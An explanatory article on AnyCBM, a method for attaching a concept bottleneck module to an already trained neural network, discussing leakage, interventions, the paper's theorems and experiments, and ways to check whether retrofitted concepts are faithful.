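# AnyCBM: turning a trained black-box network into a concept bottleneck model

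## What a concept bottleneck is and why one would add it to a trained network

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that first predicts human-readable properties of its input, called concepts, and then derives its answer from those concepts alone. A person can inspect the concepts, correct a wrong one, and get a new answer. Developers normally have to design a network as a CBM from the start. *AnyCBMs* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method, AnyCBM, that turns an already trained network into a CBM by attaching a small module and leaving the original network unchanged.

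### Embeddings, concepts and the bottleneck

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. In a network that identifies birds, the first list holds the pixel values of a photograph and the last holds one score per species. Training on labelled photographs adjusts the network's weights until the highest score usually falls on the right species. Each list in between is an embedding, the vector of activations that the network produces at one of its layers. An embedding often contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, and ordinary training does nothing to give each number a meaning that a person could name. Such a network is called a "black box" because people can read these numbers but learn very little from them.

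A concept is a human-named property of the input, such as "yellow belly", usually recorded as 1 when present and 0 when absent. The standard source of examples is Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 species in which crowdworkers, who were not birding experts, marked 312 attributes per photograph. The marks are noisy because workers can disagree about, for example, whether a belly is red or reddish-brown. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) therefore took a majority vote within each species, gave every bird of that species the winning value, and kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species share. After the vote, the concepts describe the species rather than the individual photograph, so a full set of true concepts nearly identifies the species the network has to predict.

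Koh and colleagues write a CBM as f(g(x)), where g maps an input x to predicted concepts ĉ and f maps those concepts to a predicted label. The "bottleneck" is that f receives only ĉ. In their bird model, g is a large image network and f is a single linear layer, so each species' score is a weighted sum of concept values. To build it, they resized one layer to have one neuron per concept and added a training penalty for each neuron whose value differs from that of its concept.

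Researchers built models similar to concept bottleneck models in 2009 to recognise faces and animals, but ordinary networks soon overtook them in accuracy. In 2020, Koh and colleagues showed that modern networks could close most of that gap, and focused on editing concepts at test time, which earlier work had left largely unexplored. The literature has grown quickly since. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 works, over 80% of them on images only.

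### Correcting a wing colour

An intervention replaces a predicted concept value with another, usually the true one, and the network then recomputes its answer. For example, a badly lit photograph might show a male scarlet tanager, a red bird with black wings, unlike the male summer tanager, which is red all over. The weights below are invented, but a real CBM follows the same steps.

1. The function g maps the photograph to concepts. It gets "red belly" right (1) and the wings wrong: "red wings" comes out as 1 and "black wings" as 0.
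2. The function f adds up the evidence. Suppose a red belly is worth 2 points to either species. Red wings add 3 points for the summer tanager and take 1 from the scarlet; black wings do the reverse. The summer tanager scores 2 + 3 = 5, the scarlet tanager 2 − 1 = 1, and the model answers "summer tanager".
3. A person checks the concepts against the photograph, sets "red wings" to 0 and sets "black wings" to 1.
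4. The function f runs again on the edited list. The summer tanager now scores 1, the scarlet tanager scores 5, and the answer changes.

The model's weights have not changed, and the person only had to recognise a wing colour, without knowing what a scarlet tanager is.

Koh and colleagues simulated the person by looking up the true concept values. They corrected related bird concepts as a group, so one query settled all the wing colours, and withheld the true value where the photograph hid that part of the bird. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups, partly because they chose the groups at random and many were irrelevant to the bird. They call these results optimistic because real experts make mistakes and birds of one species do not all look alike. Their other task was grading arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts,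 such as bone spurs, that radiologists had assessed. Correcting two concepts cut the typical error (root mean square error, RMSE) from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

An intervention changes a concept's value inside the model, not anything in the world, and it alters the answer only if f depends on that value. Interventions can therefore also test whether the model uses its concepts. If someone corrects concept after concept and the accuracy does not improve, f probably does not rely on them.

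### Three ways to train a CBM, and the problem of leakage

Each training example for a CBM consists of an input, its true concepts and its true label. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training a CBM on such examples.

In **joint** training, g and f learn together by minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error, where λ is a number the developer picks. In **sequential** training, g learns the concepts first, and f then learns to predict labels from g's outputs. In **independent** training, g learns as in the sequential case, but f learns from the true concepts in the data and receives g's predictions only when the finished model is used. The table gives Koh and colleagues' error rates on the birds before any intervention.

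| Training | What f learns from | Species error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | g's outputs, while g is still changing | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Sequential | g's outputs, with g fixed | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Independent | true concepts | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Ordinary network | no concepts involved | 17.5% | – |

The drawback of joint training is leakage, in which concept scores carry information beyond what the concepts mean and the rest of the model exploits it. A predicted concept is usually a score like 0.07 or 0.41 rather than exactly 0 or 1, and the exact value can encode much more than "the wings are black". Under joint training, the label error also adjusts g, which pushes g to encode hints about the species in the concept scores.

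*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) exposes this by training x-ray models with only one concept in the bottleneck and comparing each with an "oracle", a predictor given the true value of that concept. The oracle's RMSE in predicting the grade ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models had an RMSE between 0.44 and 0.50, lower than the concept's true value alone would allow, because they were passing extra information about the grade through a channel labelled, for example, "bone spur". Sequential and independent models stayed much closer to the oracle.

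Sequential training removes the incentive for leakage, because g finishes learning before f begins, but leakage still occurs. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) tests an extreme case, in which the task is to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts "is a four" and "is a five". The data contained no fours or fives, so both concepts were false for every image and f should have done no better than guessing, at 50% accuracy. With sequential training, it reached 69%. A score for "is a four" reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and everything else, so it varies from one digit to another even when the right answer is always no, and f learned to predict parity from that variation.

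Independent training prevents this because f trains only on true concepts, so it cannot learn to exploit quirks in g's scores. In the digit example, f would have received the same pair of zeros for every training image and could have learned nothing about parity from them. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that independent training may be the only one of the three regimes under which a CBM works as intended. It limits leakage, but g's scores still carry the extra information. When Margeloiu and colleagues mapped which pixels drove the "wing pattern" concept, the independent model used the whole bird, just as the joint model did.

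Independent training also has a drawback, because f is trained on zeros and ones but in use receives g's scores, which are uncertain and sometimes wrong. On the x-rays, Koh and colleagues found that the independent model was slightly worse than the other two without intervention, but better than both once all ten concepts had been replaced. It also responded best to corrections on the birds, but part of that advantage may come from how the corrections were made. In the joint and sequential bird models, f takes raw, unbounded scores, so Koh and colleagues could not correct a concept by setting it to 1. They instead used the 5th or 95th percentile of the scores in the training data, and they suspect that this hurt those models' results. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes the same trade-off: training f on predicted probabilities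 improves label predictions but harms both concept accuracy and the ability to intervene.

A bottleneck reduces accuracy much more when the concept set is incomplete, meaning that it lacks some of the information needed to predict the label. If two species differ only in their beaks and no concept mentions beaks, an f that respects the bottleneck cannot distinguish them. In information theory terms, a set of concepts C is complete when I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, which means that once the concepts are known, the input X provides almost no further information about the label Y. Mahinpei and colleagues built a toy task whose answer depends on three independent concepts and gave the model only two. A network using the true values of those two scored an AUC of 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A jointly trained CBM with the same two concepts scored 0.999 because its scores for them also encoded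 information about the third.

Researchers now disagree about whether that is a fault. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that real concept sets are nearly always incomplete and that a usable model then needs some leakage. On a version of the bird task cut down to 22 concepts, an independently trained CBM identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A model with the same 22 concepts and 500 unlabelled activations beside them reached 73.3%, predicted the concepts about as well, and still responded to corrections, provided that its training also penalised wrong answers given the true concepts. The extra activations form a side path around the concepts, called a residual, which Espinosa Zarlenga counts as a form of leakage. These results strongly support using a residual if the main goals are accuracy and the ability to make corrections,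 but less so if the answer should depend only on the listed concepts, because 47.6% is then what 22 concepts can support.

### Why retrofit a network that already works

All three regimes need concept labels for the training data, which take a lot of work to collect. For the birds, labelling 312 attributes on 11,788 photographs takes about 3.7 million judgements. Crowdworkers could make those, but labelling bone spurs requires a radiologist. *Now You See Me (CME)* (2020) also criticises CBMs for requiring concept annotations for all of the training data. Knab and colleagues add that often nobody knows the full list of relevant concepts in advance. Concept labels can, however, reduce the amount of training data needed. On the x-rays, Koh and colleagues' sequential model matched an ordinary network with only about a quarter of the data, though they found no such reduction on the birds.

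The other drawback is having to train a new model when a good one already exists. The method that Koh and colleagues describe as turning any network into a CBM requires changing a layer and retraining with concept labels. This is expensive for a large model, and the new model may be worse than the old one, as the species errors in the table show.

It takes less work to leave the network unchanged and train a probe, a small classifier that predicts concepts from an embedding. When Koh and colleagues tried this on their ordinary bird network, the probes got 9.3% of concept values wrong, compared with 3.4% for the sequential and independent CBMs. The more basic problem is that a probe only predicts concepts. If it predicts "red wings" and a person disagrees, there is no obvious way to change the embedding so that only this concept flips and the network continues from there. A retrofit, meaning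 a method that adds usable concepts after training, has to provide a way to do this. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) had already offered one technique for intervening on trained black boxes, and AnyCBM does it by learning a second mapping, from concepts back to an embedding.

Gabriele Dominici and Pietro Barbiero, of the Università della Svizzera italiana in Lugano, contributed equally to the AnyCBM paper. Their co-authors are Francesco Giannini, Martin Gjoreski and Marc Langheinrich. They posted *AnyCBMs* to the preprint server arXiv on 26 May 2024 and presented it as late-breaking work that July at the World Conference on eXplainable Artificial Intelligence in Valletta. The eight-page paper is a first report of the method, with experiments on two datasets, one of birds and one of handwritten digits.

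Dominici and colleagues state that AnyCBM applies to "any layer of a trained black box" without altering the network's weights. They report that it matches the black box in task accuracy and standard CBMs in concept accuracy, and that interventions work as effectively as they do in a CBM. Like a standard CBM, the module needs concept data, but they expect it to need less, and the data can come from a different dataset than the one that trained the network.

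The promise about accuracy is the hardest of these to keep. Koh and colleagues' bird models were 2 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network, even though all their weights could adapt to the concepts. AnyCBM has to route the answer through a list of concepts inside a network whose weights were trained without them.

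## How to build an AnyCBM, step by step

An AnyCBM replaces a stretch of a trained network with a detour through concepts. The stretch, written φ, takes the embedding h at some layer l and computes the embedding φ(h) at layer q. The detour has two parts: a concept predictor ψ_c, which maps h to k concepts, and a concept decoder ψ_y, which maps those concepts to an embedding at layer q. Dominici and colleagues define an AnyCBM as a pair (ψ_c, ψ_y) for which both routes lead to the same result:

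ψ_y(ψ_c(h)) = φ(h) for every embedding h at layer l

If this equation held exactly, the layers after q would receive the same numbers as before and give the same answers. Those numbers would also have passed through the concepts, which a person can read and change. The paper calls ψ_y the "task encoder", although it outputs an embedding, not an answer to the task.

### From a trained network to a working module

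Dominici and colleagues give this definition but no training recipe. The steps below follow from the definition. The paper doesn't specify the loss functions in steps 4 and 5, which are the natural reading of the definition. A developer needs the trained network and a set of inputs with concept labels.

1. Choose layer l, where ψ_c will take its input, and layer q, where the original network will resume. The concepts have to be recoverable from the embedding at l, and training a probe on each of several layers is a cheap way to find out. Koh and colleagues did this on their ordinary x-ray network and got the best probe from the last convolutional block.
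2. Freeze the network, so that no later step changes its weights. Layers that behave differently during training, such as dropout, should run in their test mode.
3. Run every concept-labelled input through the frozen network. For each one, store the embedding h, the embedding φ(h) and the concept labels c.
4. Train ψ_c to predict c from h, using cross-entropy as the loss.
5. Train ψ_y to produce φ(h) from the concepts, using squared error as the loss.
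6. For a new input, run the network up to layer l, apply ψ_c and then ψ_y, and pass the result to the layers after q.
7. To intervene, replace a concept value and run ψ_y and the layers after q again. Nothing before the concepts has to run a second time.

Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily. For a concept with true value c and predicted probability ĉ, it equals −c log ĉ − (1 − c) log(1 − ĉ). If the concept is present, predicting 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and predicting 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Most bird concepts are absent from most birds, by about nine to one, so a predictor can achieve a low loss by biasing its predictions towards "absent". Koh and colleagues counteracted this in their CBMs by weighting each concept's loss according to its imbalance, and the same correction makes sense for ψ_c.

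Squared error is ‖ψ_y(c) − φ(h)‖², the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the two embeddings. It weights every number equally, even though the layers after q may depend strongly on some and hardly at all on others. A developer who cares mainly about the network's final outputs could add a second penalty for any difference between those outputs with and without the module.

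None of these steps uses a task label. The target for ψ_c is the concept annotation, and the target for ψ_y is an embedding that the frozen network computes from the input. The network already learned the task from labels, so Dominici and colleagues state that the module can be trained on inputs and concept annotations alone.

On the standard bird data this advantage is smaller, because the usual concept labels come from a majority vote that requires knowing the species of every photograph. Each species' list of concepts is also unique, so the 200 lists are equivalent to 200 species labels, as Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. The original marks, which describe individual photographs, contain much less information about the species. The best classifier that Saralajew and colleagues trained on them identified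 the species of only 37.5% of the birds. A developer whose concept labels come from looking at one input at a time should expect to be closer to that situation.

### A bottleneck at one layer or across several

In the simplest case, l and q are the same layer. The stretch φ is then the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, and the module is an autoencoder. The encoder ψ_c compresses an embedding into concepts, and the decoder ψ_y is trained to rebuild the same embedding from them. All the original layers stay in use. Decoding is hard because ψ_y has to restore everything the embedding contained, including details of pose or background that are irrelevant to the answer.

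When q comes after l, the module replaces the layers in between. The decoder then predicts a later embedding, from which the network may already have dropped some irrelevant detail, but less of the original network is used after the concepts. If q is the last layer, ψ_y maps concepts directly to the class scores, and the result is an ordinary CBM on top of the black box's early layers, trained to imitate the black box's outputs. A developer who wants to see how the existing network responds to a changed concept should therefore leave some of its layers after q.

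The choice of l also affects how to interpret a poorly predicted concept. Dominici and colleagues suggest that if ψ_c cannot predict a concept, the black box may never have learned it, either because of its training data or because the concept was irrelevant to the task. But ψ_c may instead be too small, or the concept may be recoverable at an earlier layer but no longer at layer l. These two explanations are worth checking first, and comparing probes of different sizes at different layers can tell them apart.

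### What the paper does not specify

Dominici and colleagues leave out several details that someone reproducing the method would have to decide for themselves. They do not report their loss functions, the number and size of the layers in ψ_c and ψ_y, or which layers of the black box they chose. They mention independent training as a common setting when they introduce their second theorem, but do not say whether they used it for the results in their tables. They also do not say whether ψ_y receives probabilities or rounded zeros and ones, or whether their bird concepts are the species-level ones.

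The published software does not fill these gaps. The deposit of *AnyCBMs How to Turn Any Black Box into a Concept Bottleneck Model* (2024) on the research archive Zenodo contains one PDF and no code. The *High-level API* documentation for PyC, an open-source library for concept-based models, describes a ready-made CBM and a ready-made black box but no AnyCBM. It pairs binary concepts with cross-entropy, as in step 4. In *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025) give the closest published recipe, which is for image generators. They train a similar module with cross-entropy for the concepts and squared error for the embeddings.

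The size of ψ_y involves a trade-off between fitting the embeddings closely and behaving predictably. Suppose the embeddings contain 2,048 numbers and there are 112 concepts. With a single linear layer in each direction, the module has about 461,000 weights, far fewer than a modern image network. But a linear ψ_y has only 113 adjustable weights for each number in the embedding, one per concept and a constant, so it cannot in general match 200 different species exactly. A larger decoder can, but its behaviour on combinations of concepts that never occurred in training is much less predictable than that of a linear decoder, which adds the same fixed vector every time someone switches on "black wings".

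In step 5, the training regime determines whether ψ_y learns from true concepts or from ψ_c's outputs. It also affects whether the decoder's inputs are binary, and therefore how far the defining equation can hold.

### Testing the two theorems

Dominici and colleagues prove one theorem about each of two cases, using the standard terms "injective" and "surjective". A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs, and surjective if every point in its target set is the output for some input.

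Theorem 3.2 states that ψ_y is injective if φ is the identity. Suppose ψ_y returns the same embedding for two concept codes, c₁ and c₂. If ψ_c is surjective, there are embeddings h₁ and h₂ that have these codes. The defining equation then gives h₁ = ψ_y(c₁) = ψ_y(c₂) = h₂, so c₁ and c₂ are equal too.

The argument is valid, but it depends on ψ_c being surjective, which neither the definition nor the theorem requires. Surjectivity onto all 2^k binary codes is a strong assumption. In the digit task from *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (2021), the concepts are the ten digit labels, so some embedding would need the code for "both a three and an eight". The theorem still holds if C contains only the codes that ψ_c produces, but then it doesn't cover the other codes, some of which a person could easily create by intervening.

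A bigger problem is that Dominici and colleagues conclude from the theorem that ψ_y can uniquely reconstruct embeddings even though ψ_c is not injective, as in an error-correcting code where "no information is lost despite compression". The defining equation rules this out. If two different embeddings had the same concept code, the decoder would receive the same input for both and return a single embedding, which could not equal both originals. So when φ is the identity, an exact AnyCBM requires ψ_c to be injective as well. Error-correcting codes can restore damaged messages because the sender adds redundant information beforehand. Lossy compression removes information, and no decoder can recover it from the compressed version alone.

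Probabilities can avoid this problem, because two embeddings with scores of 0.91 and 0.93 for the same concept are still distinguishable. But the decoder could rebuild each embedding exactly only if the scores encoded everything in it. If the embedding also records the lighting and the branch the bird is sitting on, the scores for belly and wing colour must encode those too. In the identity case, perfect agreement with the black box would therefore usually mean complete leakage.

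Theorem 3.3 states that if ψ_c and ψ_y are trained independently and φ is a multi-layer network, ψ_y cannot be surjective. The proof is that independent training uses the true concepts, each 0 or 1, so ψ_y has only 2^k possible inputs and at most 2^k outputs. It therefore cannot cover R^q, the space of all lists of q real numbers, which is infinite.

However, the definition allows the target set H^(q) to be any subset of R^q, including a small one. If a multi-layer network always returned the same embedding, its target set would be a single point, and a decoder could cover it by returning that point. The theorem therefore needs the further condition that H^(q) has more than 2^k points. Ordinary networks with continuous inputs easily meet this condition, but it is missing from the proof.

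Independent training also matters less than the theorem suggests, because it is the binary code that limits ψ_y. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, distinguish Boolean CBMs, which round each concept to 0 or 1, from fuzzy CBMs, which pass on probabilities. A Boolean bottleneck gives the decoder at most 2^k possible inputs under any training regime, while even an independently trained decoder has more if it receives probabilities when the model is used. Its outputs still could not cover all of R^q, because a standard network whose inputs lie between 0 and 1 has bounded outputs.

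With k binary concepts, the route through ψ_c and ψ_y can produce at most 2^k different embeddings. If φ produces more than that, the two routes cannot agree everywhere, so no binary AnyCBM satisfies the definition exactly. The paper does not draw this conclusion. The ten digit concepts allow 1,024 codes, but correctly labelled images use only ten. The 112 bird concepts allow about 5 × 10³³ codes, far more than there are photographs, but the species-level labels use only 200, which leaves about 59 photographs per code.

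In practice, training satisfies the defining equation only approximately. The module can still preserve the network's answers, because the layers after q often map many different embeddings to the same answer. Whether it does depends on which inputs share a code.

### Three photographs with the same concepts

A small example with invented numbers illustrates the approximation. It has two concepts, "black wings" and "red wings", and each embedding at layer q consists of two numbers. The rest of the network subtracts the second number from the first to get a score. A positive score means "scarlet tanager" and a negative score means "summer tanager". Three photographs all have the concept code (1, 0), which means the bird has black wings and not red wings.

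A decoder that receives only (1, 0) must return the same embedding for all three. The mean of the three original embeddings, (1.5, 0.8), minimizes the squared error and gives a score of 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7.

| Original embedding | Score in the original network | Score through the module |
|---|---|---|
| (2.0, 0.4) | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| (1.6, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| (0.9, 1.2) | −0.3 | 0.7 |

The first two answers stay the same, but their confidence is now equal. The third changes from "summer tanager" to "scarlet tanager". This corrects a mistake by the black box if the bird is a scarlet tanager, but may introduce one if the photograph shows something that the two concepts do not cover. Either way, the module no longer reproduces the original network. Training ψ_y for longer would not fix this, because (1.5, 0.8) already minimizes the squared error.

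To intervene, a person changes the code to (0, 1). Suppose the training photographs with that code have the mean embedding (0.2, 1.4). The decoder returns this mean, the score becomes 0.2 − 1.4 = −1.2, and the answer is "summer tanager" for all three photographs. The intervention works as it should, but its effect is identical on each photograph because only the code passes through the bottleneck.

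Using probabilities instead of rounding would change the outcome for the third photograph. Suppose ψ_c gives it 0.55 for black wings and 0.45 for red wings, and ψ_y is linear. Its output then lies between the two means, and the score is 0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × (−1.2) = −0.155. The module agrees with the black box again, even though a person reading the concepts would still see black wings as more likely. If that person confirms the reading by setting the code to (1, 0), the score becomes 0.7 and the answer changes. Rounding can therefore make the module look more faithful to its concepts but less faithful to the black box.

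Averaging does less damage when all inputs with the same code have the same answer. This is true of the digits, where each code stands for one digit and therefore one parity, and of the species-level bird concepts, where the decoder averages only photographs of the same species. It isn't guaranteed when photographs are labeled individually, because two species can easily share a code.

Interventions also often produce codes that no training example had. If ψ_c mistakes an eight for a three, switching off "three" leaves a code of ten zeros, which belongs to no digit. The person also has to switch on "eight" before the decoder receives a code it has trained on. With the birds, correcting only the wing colour can give a list of concepts that matches none of the 200 species. The losses in steps 4 and 5 do not determine what ψ_y should return for such codes. Kulkarni and colleagues identified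 a similar gap in their module and added losses that train the decoder on edited concepts. A developer who plans to correct concepts one at a time could similarly include partly corrected codes in step 5, each paired with the embedding of the original input.

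## How to tell whether the retrofit worked

Dominici and colleagues tested AnyCBM on two tasks: telling whether a handwritten MNIST digit is even or odd, and identifying the species of a bird in CUB. Each number below is the mean of five runs with different random starting weights.

### The three experiments

The first experiment measures accuracy as ROC AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The table gives ROC AUC in percent.

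| Model | Digits: task | Digits: concepts | Birds: task | Birds: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 99.8 | – | 90.5 | – |
| CBM | 99.8 | 99.8 | 90.0 | 83.0 |
| Black box with AnyCBM | 99.6 | 98.8 | 90.3 | 84.8 |

With the module, the network scores 0.2 points lower on each task. On the birds, that drop is no larger than the variation between runs. The module's concepts are slightly worse than the CBM's on the digits and slightly better on the birds. But the CBM's 83.0 on the birds looks low. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) reports 89.8 for a plain CBM on CUB, the bird dataset, though the underlying networks may have differed. Both tasks are also easy for the decoder because their usual concept sets are complete, so neither shows what happens with an incomplete set.

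The second experiment tests interventions. Dominici and colleagues added a little random noise to the embeddings a few layers before the concepts, in both AnyCBM and the CBM. They then restored the true concept values group by group and measured task accuracy. They conclude that AnyCBM responds to interventions as well as a CBM, but they present the result only as two graphs and do not give the size of the noise. Both graphs are titled "Colored MNIST even/odd", although the caption refers to MNIST and CUB. The graph whose axis goes past 20 concept groups presumably shows the CUB bird data, since the other stops at two.

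The end of such a curve is a poor measure of recovery from noise, because once someone has replaced every concept, ψ_y receives the same code whatever the noise did. The answer then depends only on ψ_y and the layers after it. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues saw this in plain CBMs, where accuracy on clean and noisy photographs converged as more concepts were corrected. The middle of the curve is more informative, because the decoder has to combine corrected concepts with noisy ones.

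In the third experiment, Dominici and colleagues trained the black box on coloured digits and the module on grey digits with concept labels. The baseline is a CBM trained only on grey digits, and results are now given as plain accuracy in percent.

| Model | Colour: task | Colour: concepts | Grey: task | Grey: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box (colour) | 98.6 | – | 89.7 | – |
| CBM (grey) | 74.4 | 88.7 | 99.3 | 98.6 |
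| Black box (colour) with AnyCBM (grey) | 98.6 | 90.9 | 89.8 | 94.1 |

On coloured digits AnyCBM keeps all of the black box's accuracy, while the CBM, which never saw colour, does badly. On grey digits the CBM does better. AnyCBM is weak there because the black box is, and ψ_y learns to reproduce the black box's embeddings, including the ones that lead to wrong answers. So the task results mostly reflect which data each underlying network was trained on.

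The concept accuracy of 90.9% on coloured digits is hard to interpret because Dominici and colleagues don't specify how they calculated it. If the concepts are the ten digit labels, as is usual for this task, only one of them is present in any image, so a predictor that always answered "absent" would get 90% of the concept values right. If they averaged over the ten concepts, 90.9% is barely better than that and the CBM's 88.7% is worse. If they counted how often the highest-scoring digit was the right one, 90.9% is a respectable result.

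The module makes far more errors on concepts (9.1%) than on parity (1.4%), even though it is supposed to predict parity from the concepts. This may be harmless if it mostly confuses digits of the same parity, such as 2 and 4, which is plausible for a network trained only to separate odd from even. Alternatively, the exact concept scores may leak the parity. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 before they reach ψ_y would help to tell these explanations apart, because parity accuracy should stay high if the errors are same-parity confusions.

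These results are encouraging for a first report, but they cover only two small image datasets and include no comparison with another retrofit. The experiments don't measure compute, so the abstract's claim of "minimal impact on computational resources" is untested. They also don't vary the number of concept labels, so the expectation that the module needs less labelled data is untested too.

### Why task accuracy cannot show that the concepts are real

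A module can preserve a network's accuracy even when its concepts are meaningless. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) demonstrated this on retrofits that freeze a network, map its embeddings to concept scores and train a new classifier on those scores. The paper did not test AnyCBM, but the mechanism it describes also applies there.

One experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, replaced the concept predictor with random weights and trained only the final classifier. Each "concept" was then a random weighted sum of activations. As the number of random concepts grew, accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Retrofits with named concepts were only marginally more accurate than those with the same number of random concepts.

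This works because a later stage can reconstruct the original embedding from the scores. Suppose an embedding a has 2,048 numbers but varies in only m = 100 independent directions. It can then be written as a = Uz, where z is a list of 100 unknowns and U is a fixed matrix. A set of K random weighted sums gives the scores c = PUz, which is K equations in 100 unknowns. If K is at least 100, the equations almost surely have a single solution, and a linear decoder recovers the embedding exactly:

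a = U(PU)⁺c

Here (PU)⁺ is the pseudoinverse, the matrix that solves the equations. Real embeddings do not fit this linear model perfectly, but when Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a linear decoder to rebuild embeddings from random scores, its squared error fell steadily as the number of scores grew.

ψ_y, too, is trained to rebuild an embedding. If it learns from unrounded scores and the module then matches the black box, the scores preserve much of the embedding, but the score called "black wings" may still not track black wings. Rounding the scores to yes-or-no values rules out exact reconstruction, but a long list of these values can still carry a lot of information even if they don't track the concepts they are named after.

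A second experiment shows how a trained classifier's accuracy can hide errors in the predicted concepts. Schmalwasser and colleagues used synthetic images of single objects, such as a red striped square, in 36 classes defined by shape, colour and texture. They trained a concept predictor on images that shared these concepts but looked very different, such as abstract patterns. It got 98% of concepts right on images like those it had trained on, and 77% on the object images. A classifier trained on the predictor's scores still identified every object correctly. When they replaced that classifier with one that applied the correct rule from concepts to classes, accuracy fell to 21%.

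The gap was even larger with automatic concept labels from Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects matching a text description. The trained classifier was again almost perfect, but the correct rule scored 4%, where guessing would give about 3%. With a quarter of the true labels randomly corrupted instead, the correct rule still scored 98%. Random mistakes tend to cancel out in training, but if a labeller makes the same mistake every time, the predictor learns a different concept.

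A developer using AnyCBM can train the decoder ψ_y on true concepts or on the outputs of ψ_c. A decoder trained on true concepts learns which embedding should follow from "striped". If ψ_c then predicts stripes incorrectly on new images, ψ_y computes the embedding from the wrong value and task accuracy drops, so the developer notices. A decoder trained on ψ_c's outputs learns to use whatever information the scores encode, so accuracy can stay high even when the concepts are wrong. But it learns to compensate only for errors in its training data, so accuracy may still drop on a new kind of image and reveal the concept errors.

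ψ_y is small, so a developer can train it once on the true concepts and once on ψ_c's outputs, then compare the two versions. If the version trained on ψ_c's outputs is much more accurate, those outputs probably contain information that the true concepts do not. The developer should test both versions on rounded concepts as well as probabilities, because a decoder trained on zeros and ones may do worse simply from being given values in between.

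### Checking the concepts

The first check is concept accuracy on the data where the model will be used, which means labelling some of that data by hand. Accuracy on the data that trained ψ_c is a poor substitute, as the drop from 98% to 77% shows. Each concept needs its own score, compared with the score for always answering "absent". An average can hide a failure on the concept that matters most. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) had models sort cartoon robots into two types by their body parts. Their CBM detected whether a robot had knees no better than chance, and knees were also the concept that most often needed correcting.

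A low score may also just mean that the threshold for calling a concept present is in the wrong place. In one of Schmalwasser and colleagues' settings, concept accuracy fell to 70% on the task images, yet the correct rule still identified 99% of the objects. The predictor had learned almost exactly the right directions in the embedding, so the threshold was probably the problem. Moving it takes much less work than retraining.

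If nobody can label the new data, a simple classifier can still give a warning without concept labels. It is trained to tell the embeddings of the concept-labelled images from those of the task images. If its error rate is ε, the estimated distance between the two sets is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that this distance correlated above 0.9 with the actual change in concept error on the synthetic images, and above 0.85 when they moved between CUB and Broden, a general collection of concept images. AnyCBM's grey and coloured digits would be an obvious place to try this test.

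The next check is to round each of ψ_c's outputs to 0 or 1 and measure task accuracy again. Rounding doesn't change which concepts a person would read as present, so a large drop suggests that the answer depended on something else. Skirzyński and colleagues ran this check on models whose concepts came from automatic tools. Replacing the models' scores with their own rounded answers reduced accuracy about as much as inserting the true values did. In one case, correcting every concept lowered a CBM's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. A small drop is less worrying, since rounding also discards genuine uncertainty about a concept, such as whether a wing is black.

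Rounding shows whether the module depends on extra information, and a leakage score can show which concepts carry it. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define one for each concept i:

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

I(ĉ_i; y) is the information that the predicted score carries about the label y, I(c_i; y) is the information that the true concept carries about it, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the label. A positive value means that the predicted score carries more information about the label than the true concept does. A second measure does the same for the information that one concept carries about another. Both measures stayed close to zero for independently trained CBMs with rounded concepts. Across the CBMs that Parisini and colleagues trained on CUB, the first measure correlated at 0.72 with the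 accuracy lost to leakage after full correction. But low leakage does not make concepts faithful. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that leakage and unfaithfulness can each occur without the other, so a developer has to measure both.

The random-concept control repeats the procedure with random weighted sums in place of ψ_c. It should use the same number of concepts and train a new ψ_y on the random scores. Running it once with rounding and once without gives a fair baseline for each version of the module. If the random module matches the black box nearly as well as the real one does, the real module's match is not evidence for the named concepts.

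### Checking agreement with the black box

*Now You See Me (CME)* points out that Koh and colleagues' CBM is built only to solve the task, not to approximate the ordinary bird network. AnyCBM is by definition meant to reproduce a particular model, yet Dominici and colleagues report only how accurate each model is. On the grey digits, the black box and AnyCBM are each wrong on about 10% of images, but they could be wrong on the same images or disagree on as many as 20%.

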